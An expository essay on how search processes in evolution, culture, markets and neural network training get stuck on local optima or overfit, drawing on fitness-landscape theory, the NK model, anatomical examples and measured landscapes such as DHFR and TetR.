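# Trapped and Overfitted Search in Evolution, Culture, Markets and Machine Learning

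## What a search process is, and two ways it fails

A search process is any process that generates variants, scores them and keeps some of them, whether or not anyone directs it. In natural selection, mutation produces organisms that differ slightly, and the genes of those that leave more offspring make up a larger share of the next generation. The same three steps occur when a farming technique spreads by imitation, when firms compete, and when a neural network is trained. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, trace the comparison between evolution and learning back to the 1950s.

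A search process can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can stop at a mediocre solution because every small change makes that solution worse. It can also find a solution that fits past conditions so closely that it does badly in new ones.

| Search process | Variation | Scoring | Retention | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Mutation and recombination of genes | Survival and number of offspring | Genetic inheritance | One generation per round: under an hour in fast-growing bacteria, decades in many trees |
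| Cultural learning | Copying errors, experiments, new combinations of practices | Visible results, and the standing of the people who use a practice | Imitation and teaching | Days to generations |
| Markets | New products, methods and firms | Sales and profit | Reinvestment, survival, imitation by rivals | Months to decades |
| Neural network training | Small changes to the weights | Error on a batch of training examples (the loss) | New weights replace the old | Often seconds or less per step, up to months per training run |

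The differences in speed matter mostly because they affect what evidence we can collect. An engineer can train the same network a hundred times from different starting points, and a biologist can do something similar with bacteria in flasks, but nobody can rerun the history of land plants or of the car industry.

The rows also differ in where the score comes from. Nobody sets one for natural selection; "fitness" is a name for how well a type actually survives and reproduces. Engineers choose a network's loss, usually as a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the goal they care about. Network training fits the three-step scheme least well, because the usual method computes one promising change and makes it, without trying out several networks and comparing them.

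### The landscape

The standard picture of a search comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright. *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (Skipper and Dietrich, 2012) recounts that the organisers of the 1932 International Congress of Genetics wanted a short, accessible version of his difficult mathematics. Wright drew a diagram like a contour map, with plus signs on the peaks and minus signs in the hollows. Each point represented a combination of genes, and its height represented how well that combination served the organism. Wright put the number of possible combinations at about 10^1000 and guessed that some 10^800 of them were peaks. With that many peaks, a population that only climbs would almost certainly end up on one far below the highest.

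A landscape assigns a score to every possible variant, and variants one change apart are neighbours. A peak, or local optimum, is a variant that scores higher than all its neighbours, though not necessarily higher than every other variant. A valley is the set of lower-scoring variants between one peak and a higher one. An accessible path is a series of single changes that each raise the score. Higher always means better, so for a neural network, whose training loss engineers try to reduce, a lower loss means a higher score.

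Wright's drawing has had critics from the start. The historian William Provine pointed out that Wright read it in two incompatible ways, sometimes taking a point to be one combination of genes and sometimes a whole population with its mix of genes. Provine added that separate gene combinations cannot form a smooth surface. The modern definition avoids this problem by dropping the surface. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) treats the landscape as a network of separate genotypes, each linked to those that differ from it at a single position.

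The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had a more damaging objection, which he sent Wright by letter before the congress. A real landscape has thousands of dimensions, and Fisher argued that the more dimensions it has, the fewer true peaks it has, because a variant that looks like a peak in two dimensions probably has a way up in another. He thought the landscape would have a single peak with ridges leading up to it, and that ordinary selection would reach it unaided. Neither man could measure a landscape, so the dispute stayed theoretical for decades.

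### A trapped search

Two genes are enough to show the problem. Suppose each comes in two versions, a or A and b or B, and the four combinations have these fitnesses:

- ab: 1.00
- Ab: 0.95
- aB: 0.96
- AB: 1.10

A population starts at ab. Only two single changes are possible, and both make things worse, one by 0.05 and the other by 0.04. If the population accepts only improvements, it stays at ab permanently, even though AB is 10 percent better and only two changes away.

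The cause is epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Changing a to A lowers the score by 0.05 when the other gene is b but raises it by 0.14 when the other gene is B. Changing b to B lowers the score by 0.04 with a but raises it by 0.15 with A. If the two losses had added up, AB would have scored 0.91, which is lower than ab.

The starting point also matters. From Ab, both neighbours are improvements, since ab scores 1.00 and AB scores 1.10. A population that always moves to its best neighbour goes to AB. If it instead takes the first improvement that turns up, and each is equally likely to come first, it ends at ab half the time and stays there.

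This is a trapped search because it stays at a solution when its own moves do not reach a better one that exists under the same score. Whether a search is trapped therefore depends on which moves it can make. A population that could make both changes at once, or tolerate a temporary loss, would not be trapped on this landscape. Real populations sometimes go downhill. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* describes upward moves as the most consequential in both evolution and learning, neutral ones as the most common, and downward ones as occasional. "Accepts only improvements" is thus a simplification, and its accuracy depends on the population.

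Laboratory data contain the same sign pattern. *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* (Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues, 2026) tested about 15,000 versions of rubisco, the enzyme that plants, algae and many bacteria use to capture carbon dioxide. The bacteria in the experiment needed the enzyme to grow, so growth served as the score. Compared with the starting enzyme, three particular changes together lowered the score, and so did a fourth change alone, but all four together raised it significantly.

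These measurements don't establish that there is a valley, though. Four changes can accumulate in 24 different orders, and a population needs only one in which each change helps. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that changes at two of the four positions were rarely harmful and often helpful, so such an order may well exist.

### An overfitted search

In the next example, variants P and Q are neighbours, and there is no valley anywhere. The numbers are offspring per parent in two kinds of year.

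| | Wet year (sampled) | Dry year (next) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Q | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The search has sampled only wet years. P beats Q by 0.15 in those years, so the search keeps P, which is the right choice given the score available. In the dry year that follows, P does worse than Q by 0.30. Overfitting means gaining score on the conditions sampled so far at the expense of performance on new ones. Its opposite is generalisation, which means performing well under conditions that played no part in the selection. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction within evolution, between "quick fixes" and adaptation to the deeper regularities that new environments may share with old ones.

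A trapped search misses an option that does better on the same score, while an overfitted search does well on a score that did not represent later conditions. The population at ab would be just as badly off if its environment never changed again. The population that ended up with P was not stuck, and larger or more frequent mutations would not have given it any information about drought.

Biologists have long observed that asexual populations, which cannot recombine genes from two parents, often get stuck on low peaks. Leong and colleagues classify this as overfitting, but it is trapping, because the population falls short in the same environment it has been adapting to. Exposing it to a wider sample of environments is therefore not the obvious cure.

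Their other biological example is better but harder to judge. Some sparrows and shorebirds nest on or near the ground, which helps hide the nests from predators, but occasional floods destroy them. Leong and colleagues describe these birds as "overfit" to their ground habitats. They may be, but heavy losses in a rare bad year are not enough to show it. In the invented example, over ten years of which one is dry, a lineage of P multiplies by 1.20^9 × 0.70, or about 3.6, and a lineage of Q by 1.05^9 × 1.00, or about 1.6. P does better in the long run as long as dry years make up less than about 27 percent of the total. Similarly, if floods are rare enough and the birds' ancestors lived through plenty of them, ground nesting may be a sound response to all the conditions they faced, including floods. To show overfitting, one has to show that the conditions sampled were unrepresentative, and that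 some other variant would have scored slightly lower on them but done better afterwards.

### Is rubisco stuck?

A similar burden of proof applies to trapping. A solution that looks bad may be the best available trade-off, so anyone who calls a search trapped has to point to a better alternative that the search could have reached or that someone could build.

Rubisco is a good test because it might seem a clear case of a search stuck on a low peak, even after some 3.5 billion years of selection. Nearly all the carbon in living things passes through this enzyme, yet it is slow. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) reports a median speed of about seven reactions per second, compared with 20 to 80 for typical enzymes of central metabolism. Rubisco also sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, which wastes the plant's energy and carbon.

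The rival explanation is that rubisco has no higher peak to reach because it is already Pareto optimal, meaning that no property can improve without another getting worse. A faster enzyme might bind carbon dioxide less tightly. De Pins and colleagues measured rubiscos from across the tree of life and found that the fastest natural versions carry out around 30 reactions per second. The relatively fast ones occurred mostly where oxygen was scarce or where the organism had a mechanism for concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which is roughly what one would expect if there were a tradeoff between speed and binding.

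Other evidence suggests that the trade-off exists but is weaker. Related species have similar enzymes partly because they inherited them, so a correlation between two properties across species can reflect shared ancestry rather than chemistry. Bouvier, Emms and colleagues (2021), in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*, corrected for this and concluded that evolutionary history limits the enzyme's adaptation more than the trade-offs do.

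More direct evidence came from improving the enzyme. In *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a machine learning model to suggest changes to tobacco rubisco and tested them in bacteria that needed the enzyme to survive. Replacing a single amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks, raised the enzyme's speed by 29 percent and its efficiency in air by 43 percent.

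This is strong evidence that tobacco rubisco is not the best possible enzyme, but poor evidence that tobacco was trapped. The better version is one substitution away, so if efficiency in air were the whole score, the natural enzyme was never on a peak. One possible reason tobacco lacks the better version is that the enzyme has evolved slowly. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* reports that the gene for its large subunit has changed more slowly than over 98 percent of other genes. Another is that the change harms a living plant in some way that a test in bacteria does not detect. McDonald and colleagues showed that improved versions assemble correctly in leaf cells, but they have not yet grown plants that carry the new gene permanently. Until someone does, it remains unclear whether the new enzyme helps whole plants reproduce, which is the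 score that selection applied.

### Slopes, plans and copies

All four processes face landscapes, but they do not have the same information about them or the same moves. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how steeply the loss changes with each weight and then adjusts every weight a little in the improving direction. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the rule as

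α_new = α − γ · dC/dα

where α is one weight, C is the average error over the training examples, dC/dα is the slope and γ sets the size of the step. One pass of calculation yields the slope for every weight at once, and that may mean billions of them.

People often say that natural selection, by contrast, has no slope information. This is right about individual mutations, which do not arise because they point uphill. It is not quite right about populations. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change that selection causes in the average value of a trait as

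change in average = slope of fitness on the trait × variance of the trait

The slope here comes from plotting each individual's relative fitness against its trait and fitting a straight line. If taller plants leave more offspring, average height increases, and it increases twice as fast in a population that varies twice as much. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, goes further and calls a standard equation of this kind "literally gradient ascent". Frank also shows that as the variation in a population shrinks towards zero, the slope of the fitted line becomes the slope at a single point, which is what gradient descent uses.

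Natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically related, but they differ greatly in practice. A population gets information about slopes only through unequal survival and reproduction, and only in directions in which its members already differ. If every member is ab, the population has no variance and does not move. Knowing the slopes perfectly would not help it much, since every slope at ab points back to ab. Gradient descent can stop on a local optimum for the same reason.

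Planning or copying can get a search past a valley. An engineer who suspects that A and B work well together can build the inferior Ab as a prototype, lose money on it for a year and then add B. A neighbour who sees the finished AB can copy both changes at once, without passing through the valley. Natural selection cannot favour a variant today for what it might lead to later, and although bacteria do pick up stray genes from one another, no lineage can deliberately copy a rival's successful design.

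Planning also fits the three-step scheme poorly, because people revise their standards as they go. Gabora (2013) uses Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* to make this objection to theories that treat creative thought as variation and selection. Each sketch changed the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches never competed under a common score. This objection seems serious for a single person's thinking, since it is hard to say what "trapped" would mean without a fixed score. It is weaker against cultural learning as the table describes it, where the variants are practices already in use and other people score them by adopting or ignoring them.

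## How improvement by small steps gets stuck

The population at ab in the earlier example could not move because of a kind of epistasis in which two changes are each harmful alone but helpful together. Epistasis is often milder. The table shows the same two genes with only the scores changed.

| Kind of epistasis | ab | Ab | aB | AB | Uphill orders from ab to AB | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
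| None | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Sign | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0 of 2 | 2 |

With magnitude epistasis, A always helps, but it adds only 0.02 when B is present instead of 0.05. With sign epistasis, a mutation helps or hurts depending on whether the other is present. In the third row, B hurts on its own but helps after A, so a climbing population has to acquire A first. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation hurts on its own but helps once the other is present, so a climbing population can't acquire either one first, and ab is a second peak.

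*Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories* (Weinreich, Watson and Chao, 2005) reviewed experiments on microbes and found many examples of sign epistasis. One simple cause is that too much of something can be as bad as too little (*Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications*). Suppose an organism has an enzyme that is already at its ideal level of activity. One mutation raises the activity, another lowers it, and each alone halves fitness. Together they cancel out, and fitness returns to roughly where it began.

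A population can also start in the valley between two fitness peaks. Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations*, found two mutations in yeast that are helpful separately but harmful together. A population that has acquired either one becomes less fit if it adds the other.

### What it takes to have two peaks

Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011) proved in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) outline the short argument in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign*.

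Any two peaks can be joined by chains of single changes, with steps that go up or down. Each chain has a lowest point, and v is the lowest point of the chain with the shallowest dip. The variants just before and after v, x and y, both score higher than v and differ from each other by two changes. Making those two changes in the other order leads from x to y through a different variant, w. If w scored higher than v, the chain through w would have a shallower dip. So w scores lower than v, and both ways from x to y start by going down, a pattern called reciprocal sign epistasis.

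Reciprocal sign epistasis does not always create more than one peak. The example shows this if it has a third gene, with versions c and C. Variants with c keep the scores in the table's last row, and variants with C score as follows: abC 1.02, AbC 1.05, aBC 1.04, ABC 1.20. A population at abc still loses by taking A or B, but it gains by taking C, then A, then B. The only peak is ABC, even though A and B still show reciprocal sign epistasis when c is present. This is a small example of Fisher's point about extra dimensions. Srivastava and colleagues mention that recent proofs imply a more striking result. With enough genes, a landscape can have a single peak although almost every pair of genes shows reciprocal sign epistasis.

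Saona and colleagues also extended the theorem to more peaks, showing that a landscape with n peaks needs at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis. Pudwell, Chenette and colleagues (2022) proved the same bound by a different method. Saona and colleagues assume two versions of each gene and no exact ties in fitness. With ties, the result needs amending, because a landscape can then have several peaks without any sign epistasis between single mutations. The conflict appears only when groups of mutations are treated as units.

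Poelwijk and colleagues expected reciprocal sign epistasis to be pervasive in nature, because molecules often have to fit specific partners. Changing either a lock or its key alone breaks the match, but changing both may restore it. This is a good reason to expect the kind of interaction that makes multiple peaks possible, but working out how many peaks there will be requires a model of the whole landscape.

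### The NK model

The best-known such model comes from the American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, and management researchers later borrowed it for firms. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, give its standard form. A variant has N parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part makes a contribution to the score that depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. The modeller draws every possible contribution at random, once, and then leaves it fixed. The score is the average:

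F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

A case with N = 3 and K = 1 is small enough to work through by hand. Let part 1 depend on part 2, part 2 on part 3, and part 3 on part 1, and suppose the random draws come out like this:

| Own state, partner's state | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

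The variant 000 scores (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.60. Switching part 1 to state 1 lowers its own contribution from 0.6 to 0.3. It also lowers part 3's contribution from 0.7 to 0.3, because part 3 depends on part 1, and the score falls to 0.37. The other two switches also lower the score, to 0.33 and 0.40, so 000 is a peak. The variant 111, three changes away, is also a peak, with a score of 0.77.

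Raising K makes the landscape more rugged. At K = 0, each part has a better state regardless of the others, so there is one peak and any uphill route leads to it. At K = N − 1, every part depends on every other, so switching one part replaces all N contributions with new random numbers. A variant's score is then independent of its neighbours' scores. Theorists call this extreme the House of Cards model.

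*Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010) describes a typical landscape between the extremes, with N = 20, K = 4 and 679 peaks among 1,048,576 variants. The best variants are very likely to be peaks, but some peaks score no better than the average variant.

### Counting the peaks

For the House of Cards extreme the count needs almost no mathematics. A variant with L two-state parts has L neighbours. Together they make L + 1 random scores, and each is equally likely to be the highest. A given variant is therefore a peak with probability 1/(L + 1). There are 2^L variants, so the expected number of peaks is

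2^L / (L + 1)

For L = 10 that is 1,024 / 11, or about 93. *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2014) credits the result to Kauffman and Simon Levin, who published it in 1987.

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, point out that this formula largely settles the argument between Wright and Fisher. Fisher was right that peaks become rare as dimensions increase, since only one variant in 101 is a peak at L = 100. But that is still about 10^28 peaks, so Wright was also right that there are a great many. If scores were random in Wright's own illustration, with 1,000 genes and ten versions of each, there would be around 10^996 peaks, far more than the 10^800 he guessed.

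In real landscapes, however, related variants tend to have similar scores rather than random ones. In *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026) measure this similarity by γ, the correlation between a mutation's effect in one variant and its effect in a neighbouring variant. Without epistasis γ is 1, and in the House of Cards model it is 0. They show that γ and L alone determine the expected number of peaks for a broad class of landscapes in which interactions are spread evenly across the genes. With ten two-state genes, their formula gives about 93 peaks at γ = 0, about 27 at γ = 0.5 and about 3 at γ = 0.9.

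The number of peaks also depends on which genes interact. Clustering the interactions in separate blocks raises the number somewhat, because every combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole landscape. Concentrating them in a small subset of genes sharply reduces it, even if the average amount of epistasis stays the same. The share of reciprocal sign epistasis barely changes, so counting instances of it would not reveal this drop.

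The number of peaks is also a poor guide to whether a search can reach a good one. If the worst and best variants on a House of Cards landscape differ in ten positions, there are 3,628,800 orders in which to make the ten changes, and on average only 10 of them go uphill all the way. Detours that undo a change and later redo it add many more routes. Srivastava and colleagues cite a calculation that, on a large landscape with four versions at each position, an average peak has an uphill route from about 53 percent of all variants.

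NK landscapes with a small K have far fewer peaks, but uphill routes between distant variants almost disappear as the landscape grows. This happens because some small groups of parts conflict regardless of the rest of the variant, and every long route has to get past them. On either kind of landscape, a population may never take an uphill route, even if one exists.

### One peak, but too many steps

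A search can also fail on a landscape with no lesser peaks to trap it. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, built landscapes that have sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis, so by the theorem above they have a single peak. A short uphill route leads to that peak from every variant, with no more steps than there are positions to change. But a search that can compare only immediate neighbours cannot identify this route.

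In a small version with six positions, the starting variant is two changes away from the peak, but a search that always makes the best available change takes 14 steps to get there. With 2n positions, the search takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps, so each added pair of positions roughly doubles the number. At 120 positions and one step per second, the search would take about 73 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

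A different rule for choosing steps could do better on that landscape. But Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed landscapes where every uphill route from a particular starting point is exponentially long, so no rule that only climbs can be quick from there. Each landscape has a fairly simple structure, a chain of modules with eight two-state parts apiece, in which each module interacts only with the modules next to it. Even simpler interactions do guarantee a short climb. If they link parts in pairs and form a tree, with no loops, then d parts allow at most d(d + 1)/2 uphill steps, or 7,260 for 120 parts.

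A population on one of these hard landscapes can keep improving for as long as anyone observes it, so it isn't trapped. Kaznatcheev suggests that this could explain why bacteria in long-running laboratory experiments keep gaining fitness without an obvious limit. That explanation is speculative. Kaznatcheev designed the landscapes to be hard, so the proofs show that such landscapes can exist, but not how common they are. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether natural landscapes are like this, and that the models grossly simplify how populations evolve.

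### Old parts that later parts depend on

So far the parts and their interactions have been fixed, but organisms add new structures that depend on old ones. The NK model can illustrate the effect. Suppose a part affects only its own contribution, which is 0.8, and switching the part replaces that contribution with a random number between 0 and 1. The switch has a 1 in 5 chance of being an improvement. If five contributions of 0.8 depend on the part, the switch replaces all five, and the chance that their total rises is 1 in 120. An arrangement that was easy to change when it first appeared can therefore become very hard to change once other things depend on it.

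Biologists often illustrate this with the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. It leaves the brain as part of the vagus, a larger nerve, then runs down into the chest, hooks under a large artery and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour adds several metres. In fish, the corresponding branches of the vagus run directly to the gills, passing behind the arteries that serve them. As necks lengthened and the heart moved back into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve along with it. Each generation needed only a slightly longer nerve, which did almost no harm.

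Going back is harder, because a nerve cannot move across an artery unless one of them is cut. The change has to happen in the embryo, and some ways of making it would be disastrous. If the old branch failed before a new one worked, the animal's voice box, which also guards the airway during swallowing, would be paralysed. If the artery disappeared instead, then on the left side the animal would lose the arch of the aorta, the main vessel out of the heart.

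Losing the detour does less harm on the right side. In fewer than 1% of people, the stretch of artery that normally holds the right nerve down disappears early in development. The nerve then takes the direct route and works normally. The right arm gets its blood through a replacement artery, which usually causes no trouble but sometimes presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult.

In a third possible route, which looks harmless at every step, a second, direct branch grows first and the old one is lost afterwards. Mammals already have a separate nerve that runs straight to the upper part of the voice box. If such a route is open, the obstacle may be that the necessary mutation rarely or never arises, rather than a fitness valley. Nobody has measured the fitness of these intermediate forms, so the usual story of a nerve trapped on a low fitness peak is plausible but unproven.

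The nerve sends branches to the windpipe and gullet along the detour, but this seems a weak justification for the layout, because the vagus passes those organs anyway and could supply them without taking the voice box's fibres along. The length also causes problems in tall horses, whose left nerve, the longer of the two, often degenerates, so that the airway partly closes when the horse runs.

The vertebrate retina is more likely to be trapped by a real valley, though it is less clearly a defect. Its light-sensitive cells point away from the light, behind a layer of nerve cells and blood vessels. The nerve fibres leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's light-sensitive cells face the light, and it has no blind spot. The difference arises in the embryo, where the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and folds into a cup, leaving the sensitive tips of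 the cells facing the back of the eye.

Those tips now depend on a dark layer of cells behind them, which renews the light-sensitive pigment and digests worn-out material, and on a dense bed of blood vessels, which supplies oxygen. Turning the light-sensitive cells around would cut them off from both. Something similar happens when a retina detaches, and the light-sensitive cells begin to die within days. Moving the dark layer to the front first would block the light. A working reversal would therefore need several large changes at once.

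It is much less clear whether vertebrates would see better after such a reversal. Kristian Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that long support cells in the retina of guinea pigs act like optical fibres and carry light through the layers in front. Amichai Labin and colleagues found in 2014 that these cells also concentrate green and red light on the cells used for daytime colour vision. The layout therefore impairs vision less than it appears to, but much of the support cells' benefit comes from solving a problem that the layout created. The overlying nerve cells are pushed aside at the point of sharpest human vision, which suggests that they do get in the way.

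Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier made a better argument for the layout in 2009. An eye needs some distance between its lens and its light-sensitive cells, and the vertebrate arrangement puts nerve cells in that space instead of behind the eye. The space saved is considerable for a very small eye, such as a young fish's, but matters less for an eye the size of a human's. The same arrangement may therefore be close to the best available for a small fish and a compromise for us.

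## How often measured fitness landscapes trap evolving populations

A fitness landscape can in theory have one peak or an astronomical number, so only measurement can show how often populations get stuck. In an influential early attempt in 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that destroys penicillin-like antibiotics. Together, the five mutations raise resistance to one such drug about 100,000-fold. A population could acquire them one at a time in 120 different orders. Srivastava and colleagues recount that every step raised resistance in only 18 of these orders.

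This result suggests that the course of evolution may be fairly predictable, and people often cite it as evidence that evolution has little room for manoeuvre. It is not evidence of trapping, because a population needs only one uphill order and these five mutations had 18. The mutations were also not a random sample. They occur together in a highly resistant variant, so the researchers knew from the start that the combination worked. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (Schulz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically pick mutations that they already know to be helpful or that lie on a path evolution has taken. To find out where populations end up from an arbitrary starting point, researchers also have to measure the bad combinations.

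### An antibiotic target with 514 peaks

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the fitness of variants at nine neighbouring DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The gene encodes dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Four possible letters at nine positions make 4^9 = 262,144 variants, and the experiment yielded scores for 261,382 of them. The researchers grew all the variants together in a dose of trimethoprim too low to kill the bacteria, and counted each variant's DNA before and after. The variants that became more common were the fitter ones.

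The enzyme did not work in 93 percent of the variants. The researchers set aside the broken variants that had no working neighbour and analysed the largest connected part of what remained, which contained 135,178 variants. It had 514 peaks, and 408 of them scored below the natural enzyme. Another 74, or 14 percent of all the peaks, had at least a hundred times the natural enzyme's resistance.

The researchers simulated a million uphill walks, each from a randomly chosen variant, and 76.5 percent ended on a high peak despite the many poor ones. In a more realistic simulation, in which mutants competed within each population and could occasionally escape from a peak, the figure was 73.1 percent.

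Papkou and colleagues explain this by the size of each peak's basin of attraction, the set of variants from which at least one accessible path leads to that peak. The typical low peak had a basin of 28 variants, while the typical high peak had one of 93,597, or 69 percent of the landscape. Any two high peaks shared about 90 percent of their basins. Much of this overlap comes from the enzyme's chemistry. Nearly all working variants have either aspartate or glutamate at position 27 of the protein. These two amino acids are chemically similar, and changing a single DNA letter can turn one into the other. Most walks began by acquiring one of them, and many uphill routes continued from there.

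Whether a walk failed depended largely on where it started. The researchers ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 variants, and 21 percent of those variants never led to a high peak, which accounts for most of the failures. Random starting points are also an odd choice for modeling a real population, since about 87 percent of them were broken enzymes, while *E. coli*'s own enzyme already has aspartate at position 27.

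Most of the successful walks were still trapped in the strict sense, because they ended on one of the 74 high peaks other than the highest. On average, 36 percent of the walks from a given starting point ended on the high peak they reached most often, so the highest peak cannot have received a larger share. The result is still encouraging because the peaks where these populations got stuck were high.

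### Is DHFR typical?

In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) repeated the simulation and got almost the same figure, 76.4 percent. When they included every measured variant, the landscape had 4,055 peaks, and 69.1 percent of walks ended on the highest 14 percent of them. They then ran the same test on five landscapes from other experiments: a bacterial sequence that controls protein production, a yeast RNA, part of the coronavirus spike protein, a streptococcal protein that binds antibodies, and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone.

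Across the six landscapes, the share of walks that ended on the highest 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 percent. The fluorescent protein had the lowest share, not much above the roughly 25 percent that Li and Zhang found on landscapes with completely random scores.

A range that wide might only reflect differences in ruggedness, so Li and Zhang compared each landscape with a simple model called Rough Mount Fuji. In this model a variant's score is

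F = −d + η

where d is the number of changes that separate the variant from a chosen reference variant and η is a random number. The first term makes a smooth cone, and the second roughens it. When Li and Zhang raised the standard deviation of η from 0.5 to 10, the share of walks ending on the highest 14 percent of peaks fell from 96.3 to 26.4 percent.

For each measured landscape, Li and Zhang then found a model landscape of the same size with a similar proportion of peaks. Walks on the measured landscapes generally did about as well as walks on the matching model, or worse. This was also true of DHFR, and on the part that Papkou and colleagues had analysed, walks did better on the model. Li and Zhang attributed the initial surprise to "our ignorance on its expected value".

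Part of that ignorance came from a miscalculation. Papkou and colleagues thought their landscape had about as many peaks as a random one. Each variant has 27 neighbours, so they expected 1 in 28 variants on a random landscape to be a peak, or roughly 640 of some 18,000 working variants. But many of a working variant's neighbours don't work and can't outscore it, so its chance of being a peak is higher than 1 in 28. When Li and Zhang shuffled the scores among the working variants, they got about 1,490 peaks. The real landscape has about a third as many, so it is less rugged than Papkou and colleagues thought.

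Basin size also explains less about how well the walks do than it first seemed to. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes, but the correlation was strongest for the fluorescent protein, where the walks did worst. A peak's basin includes every variant from which the peak can be reached, however unlikely the route, so nearly all walks from a variant that belongs to fifty basins can still end at one mediocre peak.

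### Landscapes on which most walks end badly

The results are less encouraging for some of the DNA sequences that control genes. TetR is a bacterial protein that switches genes off by attaching to a short stretch of DNA beside them. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2024) varied eight letters of that stretch and measured how strongly TetR repressed a fluorescent marker gene, treating stronger repression as higher fitness. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) did the same for CRP, Fis and IHF, proteins that each help control many genes.

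| Landscape | Peaks | Share of peaks counted as high | Walks ending on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, part first analysed | 514 | 14% | 76.5% |
| DHFR, all measured variants | 4,055 | 14% | 69.1% |
| Fluorescent protein | 75 | 14% | 32.4% |
| TetR binding sites | 2,092 | 2.8% | 20% |
| CRP binding sites | 2,154 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Fis binding sites | 2,312 | 7.4% | 15% |
| IHF binding sites | 2,453 | 8.1% | 13% |

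For the binding sites, a peak counts as high if it works better than the natural site. Between 80 and 90 percent of walks ended at a site worse than the natural one. Still, walks on the CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes reached high peaks almost three times as often as walks on versions with shuffled scores. Simulated populations of only 100 individuals did better than the walks on these three landscapes, with 18 to 21 percent reaching a high peak, because chance can carry a small population through a valley.

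The peak counts for binding sites are uncertain because many measurements are missing. Only 27 percent of the possible TetR sites passed the quality checks, and a typical site had data for about 8 of its 24 neighbours. Such a site counts as a peak if it beats those 8, even if one of the 16 missing neighbours is better. On a random landscape with no gaps, 4 percent of sites would be peaks, compared with 12 percent in the TetR data, so the gaps must have created many false peaks. They probably also removed uphill routes, so the true success rate could be higher than 20 percent.

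Random measurement error has a similar effect because it can make an ordinary variant look better than its neighbours. When Westmann and colleagues treated TetR sites with nearly equal scores as tied, the share of successful walks rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on how much error they assumed.

A review by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, suggests that ruggedness may make evolution less predictable rather than trap it. That is a fair description of DHFR, but it seems too optimistic for the binding sites, even allowing for the missing data.

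### Measuring how far populations fall short

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because the line between high and low peaks falls in different places. A walk that ends just below the line also counts as a complete failure. Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure that avoids the line altogether, which they call navigational ruggedness:

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × f(peak)

Here P is the probability that a walk ends on a given peak, f is that peak's score as a fraction of the highest peak's score, and the sum runs over all peaks. R is therefore the average shortfall, and it is close to 0 if nearly all walks end at or near the top.

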